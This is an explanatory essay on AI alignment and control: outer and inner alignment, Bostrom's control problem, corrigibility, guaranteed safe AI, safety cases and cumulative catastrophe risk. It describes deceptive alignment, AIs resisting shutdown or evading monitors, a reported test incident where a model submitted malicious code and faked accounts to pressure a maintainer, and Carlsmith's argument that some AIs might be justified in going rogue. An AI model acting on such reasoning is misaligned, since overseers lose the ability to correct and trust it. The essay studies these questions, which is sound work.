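- Verification: did I build the system right?
- Validity: did I build the right system?
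- Control: if I built the system wrong, can I fix it?

They added security, which means preventing unauthorized people from manipulating the system.

Suppose engineers write a program to run the gates of a dam. They prove that if the river never rises by more than a metre an hour, the reservoir will stay below its ten-metre mark. This answers the verification question. Russell and colleagues describe two ways a verified system can still do harm. The assumption may be false, for example if a storm raises the river two metres in an hour. Or the requirement may be wrong. The program could keep the reservoir low by flooding a village downstream, because the requirement didn't include keeping the village dry.

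A better proof wouldn't save the village, because engineers can check the program against the requirement but have no formal statement of what is desirable to check the requirement against. Russell and colleagues note that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code. Their example of a bad specification is the dirt-collecting vacuum cleaner.

Outer alignment belongs under validity because it concerns whether the designers chose the right objective. Inner alignment is closer to verification because it concerns whether the system does what they specified, although engineers would have to check what the system has learned rather than what someone wrote.

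The control problem here is whether an operator can close the gates by hand once water reaches the village. Outer alignment doesn't cover this. The problem arises only when the engineers have already made a mistake, and they could solve it without learning how to write a good requirement.

"Control" here is much narrower than Bostrom's control problem, which covers everything a project does to keep its machine from harming the project. The two schemes also classify methods differently. Bostrom sorts them by whether they act on the machine's powers or its motives, while the engineering questions group them by what they are supposed to achieve. For example, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a longer companion to the 2015 article, lists domesticity (giving a machine modest ambitions) under control, while Bostrom counts it as motivation selection. The survey lists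 tripwires, which shut a machine down when it does something suspicious, under security, while Bostrom counts them as capability control.

A very capable machine may be hard to fix, because a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off or given different work. Either would leave the task unfinished. Russell and colleagues therefore recommend research on corrigible systems, which lack this tendency. They also recommend research on containers, in case nobody solves either validity or control. They suggest that engineers might do better to design the AI and its container together, so that the container accounts for the AI's strengths and weaknesses.

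### Solving one problem without the other

Suppose designers train a superintelligence to run a country's health service and somehow score it on exactly what people want. Throughout training, healthy patients and good medical records go together, and the machine learns to pursue good records. Once it is running real hospitals, it finds a way to improve the records without treating anyone. This is the red-door failure from the maze on a national scale. The designers have achieved outer alignment, but patients are still not safe.

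The designers might catch this in testing, but Hubinger and colleagues describe a worse possibility, deceptive alignment, in which a system understands the training objective and pursues it only as a means to some other goal. It might do so because scoring well stops the engineers from changing it. Hubinger holds that deception is never an outer alignment problem, so the designers could not remove it by writing a better objective. A deceptive system would also perform well until it no longer had a reason to pretend. Until then, people would see no need to reprogram it, which is how the writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, expects them to deal with AIs whose performance doesn't satisfy them.

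The opposite case is a bad objective in a machine that can't do much harm. A vacuum cleaner poses no control problem in the first place, so a confined superintelligence is a better example. Suppose the superintelligence's owners want mathematical proofs, but its objective, by mistake, is only to make paperclips. It runs in a sealed room, and the only things that leave are proofs that a simple program has checked. As long as the room holds, people are safe and get some useful mathematics despite the wrong objective.

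Carlsmith would say that these people have handled the alignment problem without solving it. They have built superintelligent agents and avoided a loss of control, but they can use the agents safely only for limited work. To solve the problem in Carlsmith's sense, they would have to be able to safely use the agents' main abilities. Even that definition leaves open whether the safety comes from good motives or good constraints. Carlsmith also counts never building such agents as a way of not failing, which he calls avoiding the problem. Solving, handling and avoiding the problem are all possible without outer alignment.

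A machine can also have the right objective, learn it correctly and still cause a disaster through ignorance. LaCroix describes a simple game in which one player thinks of a number and another has to guess it, and both win if the guess is right. Their interests are identical, but if there are ten numbers, the guesser will be wrong nine times out of ten. In the health service, perhaps only the factory staff know that one batch of a drug is contaminated. A machine whose only objective is healthy patients could then poison thousands of them. Bostrom's control problem remains unsolved, because the machine has harmed the interests of the people who built it. But this isn't a loss of control in Carlsmith's sense, because no AI has sought power that people didn't mean it to have.

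LaCroix draws the stronger conclusion from such cases that unequal information causes these problems and conflicting values only make them worse. An economic result supports this claim. A principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that gets the agent to do exactly what the principal would have done, even when the two want different things. LaCroix infers that people and machines will need something as expressive as human language to align their values closely.

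The economic result depends on someone being able to enforce the contract, and economists often assume that a court can do this. If people could read a superintelligence's entire plan to seize the country's power stations, they would have perfect information, but no contractual penalty would deter a strong enough machine. Outer alignment affects only the machine's values, while safety from a very capable machine also depends on what it and the people around it know, and on who is stronger.

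In the last case, a machine works perfectly for a malicious owner. Suppose a doomsday cult trains a superintelligence on an objective that exactly matches the cult's intentions, and the machine carries it out. The cult's objective, like the fraudster's, is outer aligned by the 2019 definition but not by the 2020 one. The cult has also solved Bostrom's control problem, since its machine doesn't harm the cult's interests, whatever it does to everyone else. The engineers' security question doesn't cover this case either, because the cult is an authorized user.

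*AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* says that almost all technical work on alignment is in practice work on "aimability", or getting an AI to do what its owner intends. Success in this work would help a doomsday cult as much as anyone. A political scientist who commented on *Superintelligence 13* complained that the other commenters kept writing about what "we" should do, when politics always includes "them". The same complaint applies to definitions of the control problem. Bostrom's definition is about whether a project is safe from its own machine, while Russell's and Yampolskiy's are about whether humanity is safe. If a doomsday cult built an AI that did what the cult intended, the project would be safe from its machine, but humanity would not be safe.

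### The benevolent machine that nobody could stop

Now suppose that well-meaning designers train a superintelligence on an objective that captures what people want, and it learns that goal and no other. It runs the courts, the hospitals and the power stations. It asks when it is unsure, and it has never refused a clear order. But it is so powerful that if it ever did refuse one, nobody could switch it off or make it obey. Have the designers solved the control problem?

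By Bostrom's definition they have. The argument goes like this:

1. A project solves the control problem if its machine does not harm the project's interests.
2. A superintelligence is very good at getting what it wants, so if it wants to avoid causing harm, it will seldom cause any.
3. This machine wants to avoid harming people and will go on wanting to.
4. The project's interests are the same as people's.

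The designers have therefore succeeded, and being able to stop the machine would add nothing.

The third premise is assumed in the thought experiment. In practice, people would have to infer it from the machine's behaviour, and a deceptive machine would have behaved the same way so far. That is a reason to want a way to stop any actual machine, but it doesn't refute the argument, which is about a machine that really is benevolent.

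LaCroix's remark that people value being in control raises a subtler difficulty for the first premise. If people want to be able to stop the machine, then a machine that does what they want has to make itself stoppable if it can. So the case is consistent only if people don't want this power or the machine can't give it to them. The machine might be unable to, since one that clever could probably get around any switch it built.

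Someone who thinks people must keep the final say would argue instead:

1. People have solved the control problem only if they have the final say over the machine.
2. They have the final say only if they would get their way even when the machine wanted something else.
3. If this machine wanted something else, nobody could stop it.

The designers have therefore failed. Russell's demand that people keep their supremacy supports the first premise. The second is more doubtful, because people arguably have the final say as long as the machine gives way whenever they object. Russell's proposed machine, which lets people stop it because it is unsure what they want, would meet this weaker condition but not the stronger one, because people would still depend on its willingness to be stopped.

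The philosopher Robert Sparrow has given a reason to insist on the stronger condition, which Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, lays out in order to dispute it. It draws on Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. Pettit compares someone with a kind master to a horse whose rider lets the reins hang loose. The horse goes where it likes, but only because the rider allows it, so it is not free. In outline, Sparrow's argument is:

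1. People should want to be free.
2. To be free, they must not be dominated, which means that nobody may have the power to interfere in their choices in a way they can't control.
3. A friendly superintelligence would have this power even if it never used it.

People should therefore not want a friendly superintelligence to exist. Sparrow considers the reply that a friendly machine would consult people before it acted. Good governments do that too, but people couldn't overthrow this machine as citizens can ultimately overthrow a government. Another reply is that designers could make the machine incapable of wanting to harm people. Sparrow doubts that something with such limits would be a genuine agent. Luck answers that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this makes them less of an agent. Luck is surely right, but this doesn't help anyone build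 the limits.

Luck then points out that Sparrow's argument works equally well against God, who could also interfere without permission and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who would be glad to learn that a perfectly good God exists must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck's reply won't persuade people who would not be glad, and it compares a machine that engineers have to build with a being that is good by definition.

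Luck mainly objects to the first premise, and compares two imagined futures. In the first, a friendly superintelligence can never act against humanity's interests. People use it to transform themselves, become decadent and fearful, and decide to attack every alien civilization that might threaten their luxury. They destroy or dominate all other sentient life. The second future is identical until the attack, which the superintelligence prevents. This superintelligence dominates people, but Luck thinks its future is plainly better. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons. Parents have a similar power over children, and Luck cites Anca Gheaus's argument that removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck accepts that adults differ from children in ways that matter here.

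The example shows that a power to overrule humanity could do some good. It doesn't show that creating one would be wise, because Luck stipulates that the machine interferes only when it should. Luck isn't confident that a real friendly superintelligence would do the same. The machine also protects aliens from people, which is easier to justify than overruling people about their own lives.

### Whether people should have control

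Luck's decadent humanity also shows how human control might be unsafe. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that an apparently benevolent machine has disastrous goals, and that giving people the final say would prevent nine out of ten of those disasters, reducing the risk from the machine to 0.1 per cent. But people with the final say can also order a good machine to do something terrible. If the chance of an equally bad disaster from this is more than about 0.9 per cent, giving them the final say makes the world more dangerous. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the case for human control depends on how trustworthy the machine is compared with whoever would be in charge of it.

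The comparison also depends on what kind of control people have. A dictator who can command a superintelligence can use it to invade a neighbour. If the dictator can only switch it off, there is little harm he can do with that power beyond losing the machine's help. An off switch alone would therefore give people much of the protection with less danger. It could still enable harm in some cases, since Luck's decadent humans could switch the machine off and then launch their attack.

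Carlsmith worries that human control could be unjust as well as dangerous, for the following reasons:

1. Advanced AIs may be moral patients, whose interests count for their own sake.
2. Human control as people now practise it involves confining AIs, watching them, altering or deleting them when convenient, and having them work without pay or rights.
3. Treating moral patients in this way is seriously wrong unless something very important justifies it.

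If all this is right, some AIs might be justified in going rogue, even by human moral standards. Carlsmith adds that the future could go better if they did, for instance if an AI with good values escaped from a human dictator. Nobody knows whether the first premise is true. Even if it is, a defender of human control could argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies a good deal of confinement.

Carlsmith nevertheless works on preventing AIs from going rogue. He bets that it is better for people to have this ability than to lack it, at least if they are going to build powerful AIs anyway. He treats the question of when to use it as separate. Sparrow's argument makes the two questions hard to separate. If an unused power to interfere is enough for domination, people who could delete an AI whenever they liked would dominate it even if they never deleted it. Pettit's remedy is for citizens to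 meet as equals who can resist each other, but a superintelligence and a human are not equals. If AIs are moral patients with a claim to freedom, either humans or AIs will probably be dominated in a world with superintelligence.

The benevolent machine is outer aligned however one answers this question. The disagreement is over whether a machine's willingness to obey is enough to give people control.

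| Case | Does the objective match the designers' intention? | Is the project safe from its machine (Bostrom)? | Is humanity safe, and does it have the final say (Russell)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence trained on the right objective learns another goal | Yes | No | No |
| A vacuum cleaner gets points for dirt but can't empty its bin | No | Yes, though it never posed a control problem | Yes, though it never posed a control problem |
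| A superintelligence that wants paperclips is sealed in a room | No | Yes, while the room holds | Yes, while the room holds |
| A superintelligence with the right goal lacks a vital fact | Yes | No | No |
| An obedient superintelligence belongs to a doomsday cult | Yes | Yes | No |
| A benevolent superintelligence is too strong for anyone to stop | Yes | Yes | Only if its willingness to obey is enough |

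## What a guarantee of safety says

The benevolent machine was safe only because the thought experiment made it so. Before people switch on a real machine, they need an argument that it is safe. The most demanding kind is a guarantee, which establishes in advance that a stated harm cannot happen, or has at most a stated probability, under stated assumptions. Anyone relying on a guarantee should know:

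- which harm it excludes
- which systems and environments it covers
- what it assumes
- how long it lasts
- whether it makes the harm impossible or only unlikely

People can easily read more into a guarantee than it contains. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a critic's example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed. The guarantee didn't cover the physical landing, and a defective transistor could still have ended the mission.

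### A tank that can't overflow

Suppose the level in a water tank is always a whole number. It starts at 5, and the tank overflows at 10. At each step, the inflow adds 0 or 1. If the level is 8 or more when a step begins, a valve lets out 1 during that step.

The level never exceeds 8. An engineer could simulate a thousand steps to check this, but that wouldn't settle what happens at step 1,001. A proof can cover every step if it uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Here the invariant is "the level is at most 8":

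1. The level starts at 5, so the condition holds at the start.
2. If the level is 7 or less, it rises by at most 1, so it is still at most 8.
3. If the level is 8, the inflow adds at most 1 and the valve takes out 1, so it is still at most 8.

The last two lines cover every level the condition allows, so no step can break the condition, however many came before it. The proof is short because it covers only a single step from any allowed level, not the tank's whole history.

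A condition that holds at the start may not keep holding. For example, "the level is at most 7" is true at the start, but the valve is still shut at 7, so the level can rise to 8. Finding an invariant for a large program can be very hard, and no method can do it for every program, but checking one is much easier. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize, and says that 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof. People can therefore let an AI they don't trust look for the proof. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) likewise says that an AI may suggest an invariant for a checker to test, but that a system isn't verified just because the AI says it is safe.

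### A storm, a sticking valve and poisoned water

In a storm, the inflow might be 3, which raises the level from 5 to 8 in one step. The valve then opens, but in the next step it drains only 1 while another 3 flows in, so the level reaches 10 and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but its model of the world was wrong about the inflow.

Now suppose the inflow stays within its limit, but the valve has one chance in 1,000 of sticking whenever it should open. The engineers can no longer guarantee that the tank won't overflow, but they can still state a probability. An overflow takes at least two failures, because each one lets the level rise by only 1. If the engineers also assume that failures are independent, the chance of two or more in 100 steps is less than 0.5 per cent, though it grows with the number of steps. But if rust causes the first failure and the valve then stays stuck,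 the level keeps rising until the tank overflows. With a constant inflow, the chance of an overflow within 100 steps is then about 9 per cent.

Finally, suppose the valve works and the inflow is normal, but a factory upstream leaks poison into the water. The level never exceeds 8, as the specification requires, but the people who drink from the tank die. The specification left out the poison, just as the dam's requirement left out the village. This is the outer alignment problem again, with a specification in place of a training objective.

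A guarantee of safety can hold even if the system's training objective is wrong, as it was for the superintelligence sealed in a room. If an AI operates the tank and its designers have rewarded it for high water, a mechanical valve that it can't interfere with will still prevent an overflow. The specification, however, has to match people's wishes. It is easier to write than a perfect objective because it only has to rule out certain harms and needn't rank everything else. But the guarantee doesn't protect against harms that the specification leaves out.

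### Test records, experts and promises

A long record without accidents is evidence of safety, but it isn't a guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by 17 researchers, gives the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without its test driver intervening. It concludes that the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is slightly too strong, because a car that failed once every million miles on average would have a 37 per cent chance of producing the same record. With 95 per cent confidence, the engineers could claim only that the rate was below about three per million miles.

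The figure also holds only if driving conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to sharing the road with them. They add that users bypassed ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although OpenAI had evaluated it for months. A system's test record could be even less informative if the system can tell a test from real use. Tests can support a probabilistic guarantee, as they did in Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theorem, but only with an assumption that connects behaviour in the tests to behaviour afterwards.

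An expert's confidence is even harder to check. *Safety without alignment* (Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori, 2023) prints a script of about twenty lines that ChatGPT wrote to delete every file in one folder that also appears in another. The three researchers examined the script for safety and called it correct, but warned that it isn't robust if the user names the same folder twice. They missed that the script compares files by their full paths, which include the folder's name, so with two ordinary separate folders it finds no matches and deletes nothing. If the user names the same folder twice, every file matches and the script deletes them all.

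A promise differs from both because it is a commitment by a person or a company. A kettle's two-year guarantee is a promise to replace it if it breaks, and the maker can keep that promise however many kettles break. A promise of this kind could not cover a catastrophe, because nobody could replace what people would lose.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a general form for guarantees about AI, which they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three components:

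- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can audit, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

For the tank, the world model is the rules for the inflow and the valve. The specification is that the level never reaches 10, and the verifier would be a program that checked the invariant.

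The verifier can prove an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of proving that harm is impossible. It can also give an estimate that is certain to approach such a limit with more computation. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that this estimate is weaker, because at any given moment it may still have missed some ways for things to go wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The lowest grade for world models is having none. Higher grades include a trained simulator that nobody can inspect and, above that, a model that engineers have proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. At the highest grade, no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. The highest grade of specification "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts".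 Writing such a specification would require solving the hardest version of outer alignment first. The near-term examples in the paper are much less demanding. They include a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

The main objection is that any proof is about a mathematical model, and the world may differ from that model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds notes that the two can differ even inside the computer, because a proof about a neural network may treat its numbers as real numbers while the computer uses rounded ones. Hatfield-Dodds adds that reality is complicated and partly unknown.

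The reply is that a model can be cautious instead of exact. A model that predicts only a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. The tank's engineers could likewise allow for any inflow from 0 to 3 and fit a valve that opens at 7 and can take out 3. They would need a bigger valve, but the level would never exceed 9 and they wouldn't have to forecast the weather.

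They would still have to be right that the inflow never exceeds 3. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) explains why no proof can settle this kind of question. To certify that a model includes everything relevant, someone would have to establish what it leaves out, which they can't do by reasoning within the model. The paper makes an exception for cases where people have explicitly bounded both what they want and the world the system operates in. A chess program that can only output moves comes close to this, unlike an AI that runs a power grid.

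Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. I think this is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but writing them down doesn't make them true. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. I find this less convincing, because the AI needs to predict the results of the plan it has chosen, while a verifier needs a model that covers everything the AI might do. The AI's model might also be in a form that people can't read.

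Engineers can limit the damage from a bad model by monitoring the running system and switching to a simpler backup when observations contradict the model. They can also approve the AI for a limited time, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe state unless it passes verification again. A shorter period leaves less time for the model to fail. If the model has at most one chance in 1,000 of being wrong at each step, a proof about 100 steps justifies only about 90 per cent confidence.

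The specification can also fail by leaving out a kind of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a capable system may exploit a proxy for harm like any other proxy, so they require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, after which it gains nothing by pushing further on that measure. But the system may still cause harm while optimizing for something else. If the AI running the tank is also supposed to save money, it might buy the cheapest water available, even if it is poisoned, without ever violating a specification about water levels.

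### What has come of the proposal

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research area. The largest attempt to build it is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) described the programme's aim as showing how to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that identifies and reduces the risks posed by other AI agents.

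ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated machine learning team because Dalrymple now expected general AI models to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme later dropped a planned round of projects on physical systems in favour of cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, events had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

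The programme is now building tools that let many AI agents produce software with proofs attached, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall. Ammann cites an earlier success for verified software, the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), which withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The change of plan means that the programme's main effort no longer goes into getting the world to put a gatekeeper between powerful AI and everything else, but it isn't evidence against the mathematics.

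Outside the programme, *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) presents a proof about an AI agent that is close to the tank proof. It concerns PocketFlow, a small program that turns a language model's outputs into actions. The proof treats the AI as a source of arbitrary actions from a fixed list and shows that PocketFlow will carry out only those a written policy allows. Like the tank proof, it covers the starting state and then a single step from any permitted state. Dafny, a proof-checking language, checks the proof.

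The argument doesn't depend on the AI's training, honesty or intelligence, so the guarantee would hold even for a deceptive superintelligence, provided that everything the AI does to the outside world goes through the list. A bug in the operating system could open another route, and Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in Linux that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They also exclude truthfulness from the guarantee, so if the policy lets the AI send email, it could still send a persuasive lie.

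| | The tank | The tank with a sticking valve | Moon and Varshney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm excluded | Overflow | Overflow | An action the policy forbids |
| What it covers | This tank, with any pattern of inflow within the limit | The same | PocketFlow, with any AI |
| Main assumptions | Inflow is at most 1 and the valve works | Inflow is at most 1 and failures are independent, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 each time | Every outside effect goes through the verified software |
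| Time span | Unlimited | 100 steps | Unlimited |
| Strength | Certain | Less than 0.5 per cent chance of harm | Certain |

Moon and Varshney could leave most of the world out of their proof because it covers only what crosses a software boundary. Progress is slower where people need a model of the situation itself. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested whether language models could write formal models of games. Of 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The language models tended to add structure that the situation didn't support. An invented level of bidding, for instance, changes the quantity that a safety calculation measures, and even a perfect planner can't correct for that.

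Specifications have a similar problem. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations from plain language into formal specifications are usually well formed but often have the wrong meaning. A proof based on such a faulty specification can give false assurance. According to the survey, runtime monitoring, which checks a system while it operates, is the most mature method, but its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead.

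Researchers disagree about how much certainty to aim for. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a model of their surroundings in a form that a verifier can analyse, and update that model as they go. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) favours methods from control theory that treat randomness explicitly, and thinks that high-probability limits may be more practical than absolute guarantees for language models, whose outputs are partly random.

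### Safety cases

Other industries usually rely on safety cases rather than proofs. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), safety cases were formally introduced in the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them.

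A safety case can draw on almost any relevant evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists expert forecasts, tabletop exercises and formal proofs as evidence. For the tank, the engineers might combine the proof with rainfall records, the manufacturer's tests of the valve, a maintenance plan and regular water samples. The additional evidence supports the proof's assumptions, and the water samples address a harm the proof doesn't cover. But somebody has to judge whether the evidence shows that the risk is acceptable, and competent people may disagree. The approaches can overlap, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves call for safety cases that include quantified guarantees.

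Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers have adopted the term without enough of the practice behind it. Many AI safety cases begin only when the system is ready for release, and amount to a claim that tests found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing is only one step. One example of an AI safety case cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but does not explain why the evidence supports it.

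In established practice, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and keep revising it until they retire the system, so it suits a changing world better than a fixed proof does. If a factory opens upstream, the tank proof remains valid but still does not cover poison, whereas the engineers should reopen the safety case. They may not do so. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise used to justify what the company has already built.

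### A guarantee without human values

Kornai and colleagues want guarantees but think human values are a poor basis for them. People disagree about morality, and reconciling their values could take centuries. Kornai and colleagues also reject Wiener's demand that people be sure of the purpose they put into a machine, because they think it treats the machine as a slave. An agent that keeps improving will get better at escaping constraints others impose on it, so they look for a kind of safety that grows stronger as the agent becomes more rational.

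They find it in an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, which goes roughly like this:

1. Any agent that acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being, whatever the purpose is.
2. It must therefore claim a right to them.
3. Its only basis for this claim is that it is an agent with purposes.
4. Other agents with purposes have the same basis, so it must grant them the same right.

If this is correct, an agent that denies other agents' rights contradicts itself. A sufficiently rational machine would then respect people's freedom and well-being without anyone having to teach it human values. David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller formalized the argument in 2019 and checked it with a theorem prover.

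The check shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that the premises are true. The second premise is the most doubtful. A machine could want freedom, and fight for it, without believing that anybody has a duty to provide it. A machine might also accept the whole argument and ignore it, just as people, in Kornai and colleagues' example, eat cheesecake when they know they shouldn't. They say it is an open problem whether a machine's reasoning would govern the part of it that pursues rewards, and propose to study this in a sandbox where the machine can act only by using theorem provers. They say much of the work is still a research plan.

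Even if it succeeded, somebody would have to decide what counts as freedom and well-being. Kornai and colleagues describe two wealthy parents who disagree about their child's schooling: one wants the most expensive private school, and the other believes in public education. Both want what is best for the child, but the principle doesn't determine which school that is. A machine that protected everyone's well-being would have to settle many such questions, and if its definition of well-being differed from people's, it could harm them without contradicting itself.

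## The argument that a guarantee must hold indefinitely

The engineers' guarantee for the tank with a sticking valve lasted 100 steps. That may be enough for a water tank, because they can inspect the valve and start counting again. The teachers of the Berkeley course wanted much more for machines cleverer than people: control that lasts indefinitely, guaranteed before deployment. Several writers have supplied parts of an argument for this. Put together, it goes:

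1. People can't undo a catastrophe caused by such machines.
2. The machines, or their successors, will keep running.
3. A risk that recurs and doesn't shrink fast enough adds up until catastrophe is practically certain.
4. When machines become more capable or modify themselves, earlier assurances about them stop holding.
5. People may lose the ability to correct the machines.

Before anyone switches on such a machine, therefore, its designers need a guarantee of safety with no end date.

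Each premise rules out an alternative to an indefinite guarantee. If people could recover from any catastrophe, they could learn by trial and error. If the machines ran for only a year, a one-year guarantee would be enough. If people could always correct the machines, they could give a short guarantee and renew it before it ran out.

### Catastrophes that people can't undo

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) view that if researchers build a superintelligence with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction, which would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Yampolskiy notes that people may get several attempts at controlling weaker machines but only one at the hardest case.

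Suppose a monitor catches half of all attempts at sabotage, and an AI can ruin a research programme only by tampering with ten separate experiments. If people can repair everything after catching it once, and the monitor's misses are independent, the AI has about one chance in 1,000 of getting through all ten. But if it only has to escape from its computer once, and nobody can bring it back, it has one chance in two. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) accordingly makes separate arguments that the company can deal with reversible and irreversible threats.

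One objection is that most failures aren't catastrophes, and people learn from them. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that this did no real-world harm. AISI has since improved its security and monitoring and studied why the model did it.

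This is how engineers make most technologies safe, and it may work for AI for some time. But it works only if early failures are small and resemble later ones. If a machine fails seriously only once it is strong enough to succeed, the small failures may not give enough warning.

The premise is also more relevant to how unlikely a catastrophe should be than to how long a guarantee should last. For example, a bomb that might destroy the world when tested would need an extremely strong guarantee of safety, but only until the test was over.

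### Machines that keep running

People seldom abandon a useful technology, and software is easy to copy. AI systems may also help to design their own replacements. One of the definitions Yampolskiy collects therefore requires designers to ensure that "when the AI builds successors, it does so well". A guarantee that covered only the original machine would no longer be enough once that machine built another.

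People could instead use a superintelligence for one task, such as designing a vaccine, and then shut it down. They could also stop building more powerful systems. Carlsmith points out that a world can be permanently safe from loss of control either because people know how to build stronger machines safely or because nobody is building them.

However, shutting down one machine doesn't erase the knowledge of how to build it, and somebody else may build another in 50 years. This supports the premise if the premise is about all such machines, but it creates a problem for the conclusion, which is about what a designer needs. As in Juliano's argument about copied programs, a perfect guarantee for one machine doesn't protect people from another. If safety has to last forever, it has to come from laws, institutions and many successive designers.

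### How a small risk adds up

Let h₁ be the hazard in the first year, meaning the probability of catastrophe in that year, and let h₂ be the hazard in the second year, given that there was no catastrophe in the first. The probability of surviving n years is then

Sₙ = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

When every hazard is below 1, people have some chance of surviving forever if and only if the sum of all the hazards is finite.

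Suppose the sum grows without limit. For any hazard h, 1 − h is at most e^(−h). Multiplying these inequalities gives

Sₙ ≤ e^(−(h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)).

As the sum grows, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, and the chance of survival shrinks with it.

Now suppose the sum is finite. Then after some year N, the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so anyone who reaches year N has a better than even chance of surviving forever. The chance of reaching year N is also above zero, because it is a product of finitely many positive numbers. The overall chance of surviving forever is the product of these two chances, so it is above zero too.

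The result is easiest to see with some invented hazards.

| Hazard | Sum of all hazards | Survival for 100 years | For 1,000 years | For 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% every year | Infinite | 90% | 37% | Practically 0 | 0 |
| 1% in the first year, then halving yearly | 2% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | Infinite | 95% | 93% | 87% | 0 |
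| 50% in the first year, then halving yearly | 100% | 29% | 29% | 29% | 29% |

At a constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year, people have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 years. If the risk instead starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, they have a 98 per cent chance of surviving forever. The rate at which the risk falls therefore matters more in the long run than the risk in the first year.

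The chance of survival can tend to zero even if the hazard falls every year. If each year's hazard is 1 per cent divided by the number of the year, it falls from 1 per cent to 0.5, then 0.33, then 0.25. Each doubling of the total time still adds at least half a percentage point to the sum of the yearly hazards, so the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival tends to zero.

For AI, risk may build up with each use of a system as well as with each year. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times. If each use had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, a billion uses would carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Großmann adds that a system able to copy itself could multiply a single failure, and that competition may favour systems that perform well over systems that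 behave well. Either could make the hazard rise.

The mathematics is correct, but a catastrophe that is "practically certain in the end" may be very far off. When the hazard is 1 per cent divided by the number of the year, the chance of survival doesn't fall to one half for nearly 10³⁰ years, far longer than the universe has existed. The hazard that starts at 50 per cent has a finite sum, yet it gives people only a 29 per cent chance of surviving forever. People should prefer the first world, even though catastrophe is eventually certain there. Whether the sum is finite is therefore a poor test of whether a machine is safe enough to build, although it does determine whether survival forever is possible.

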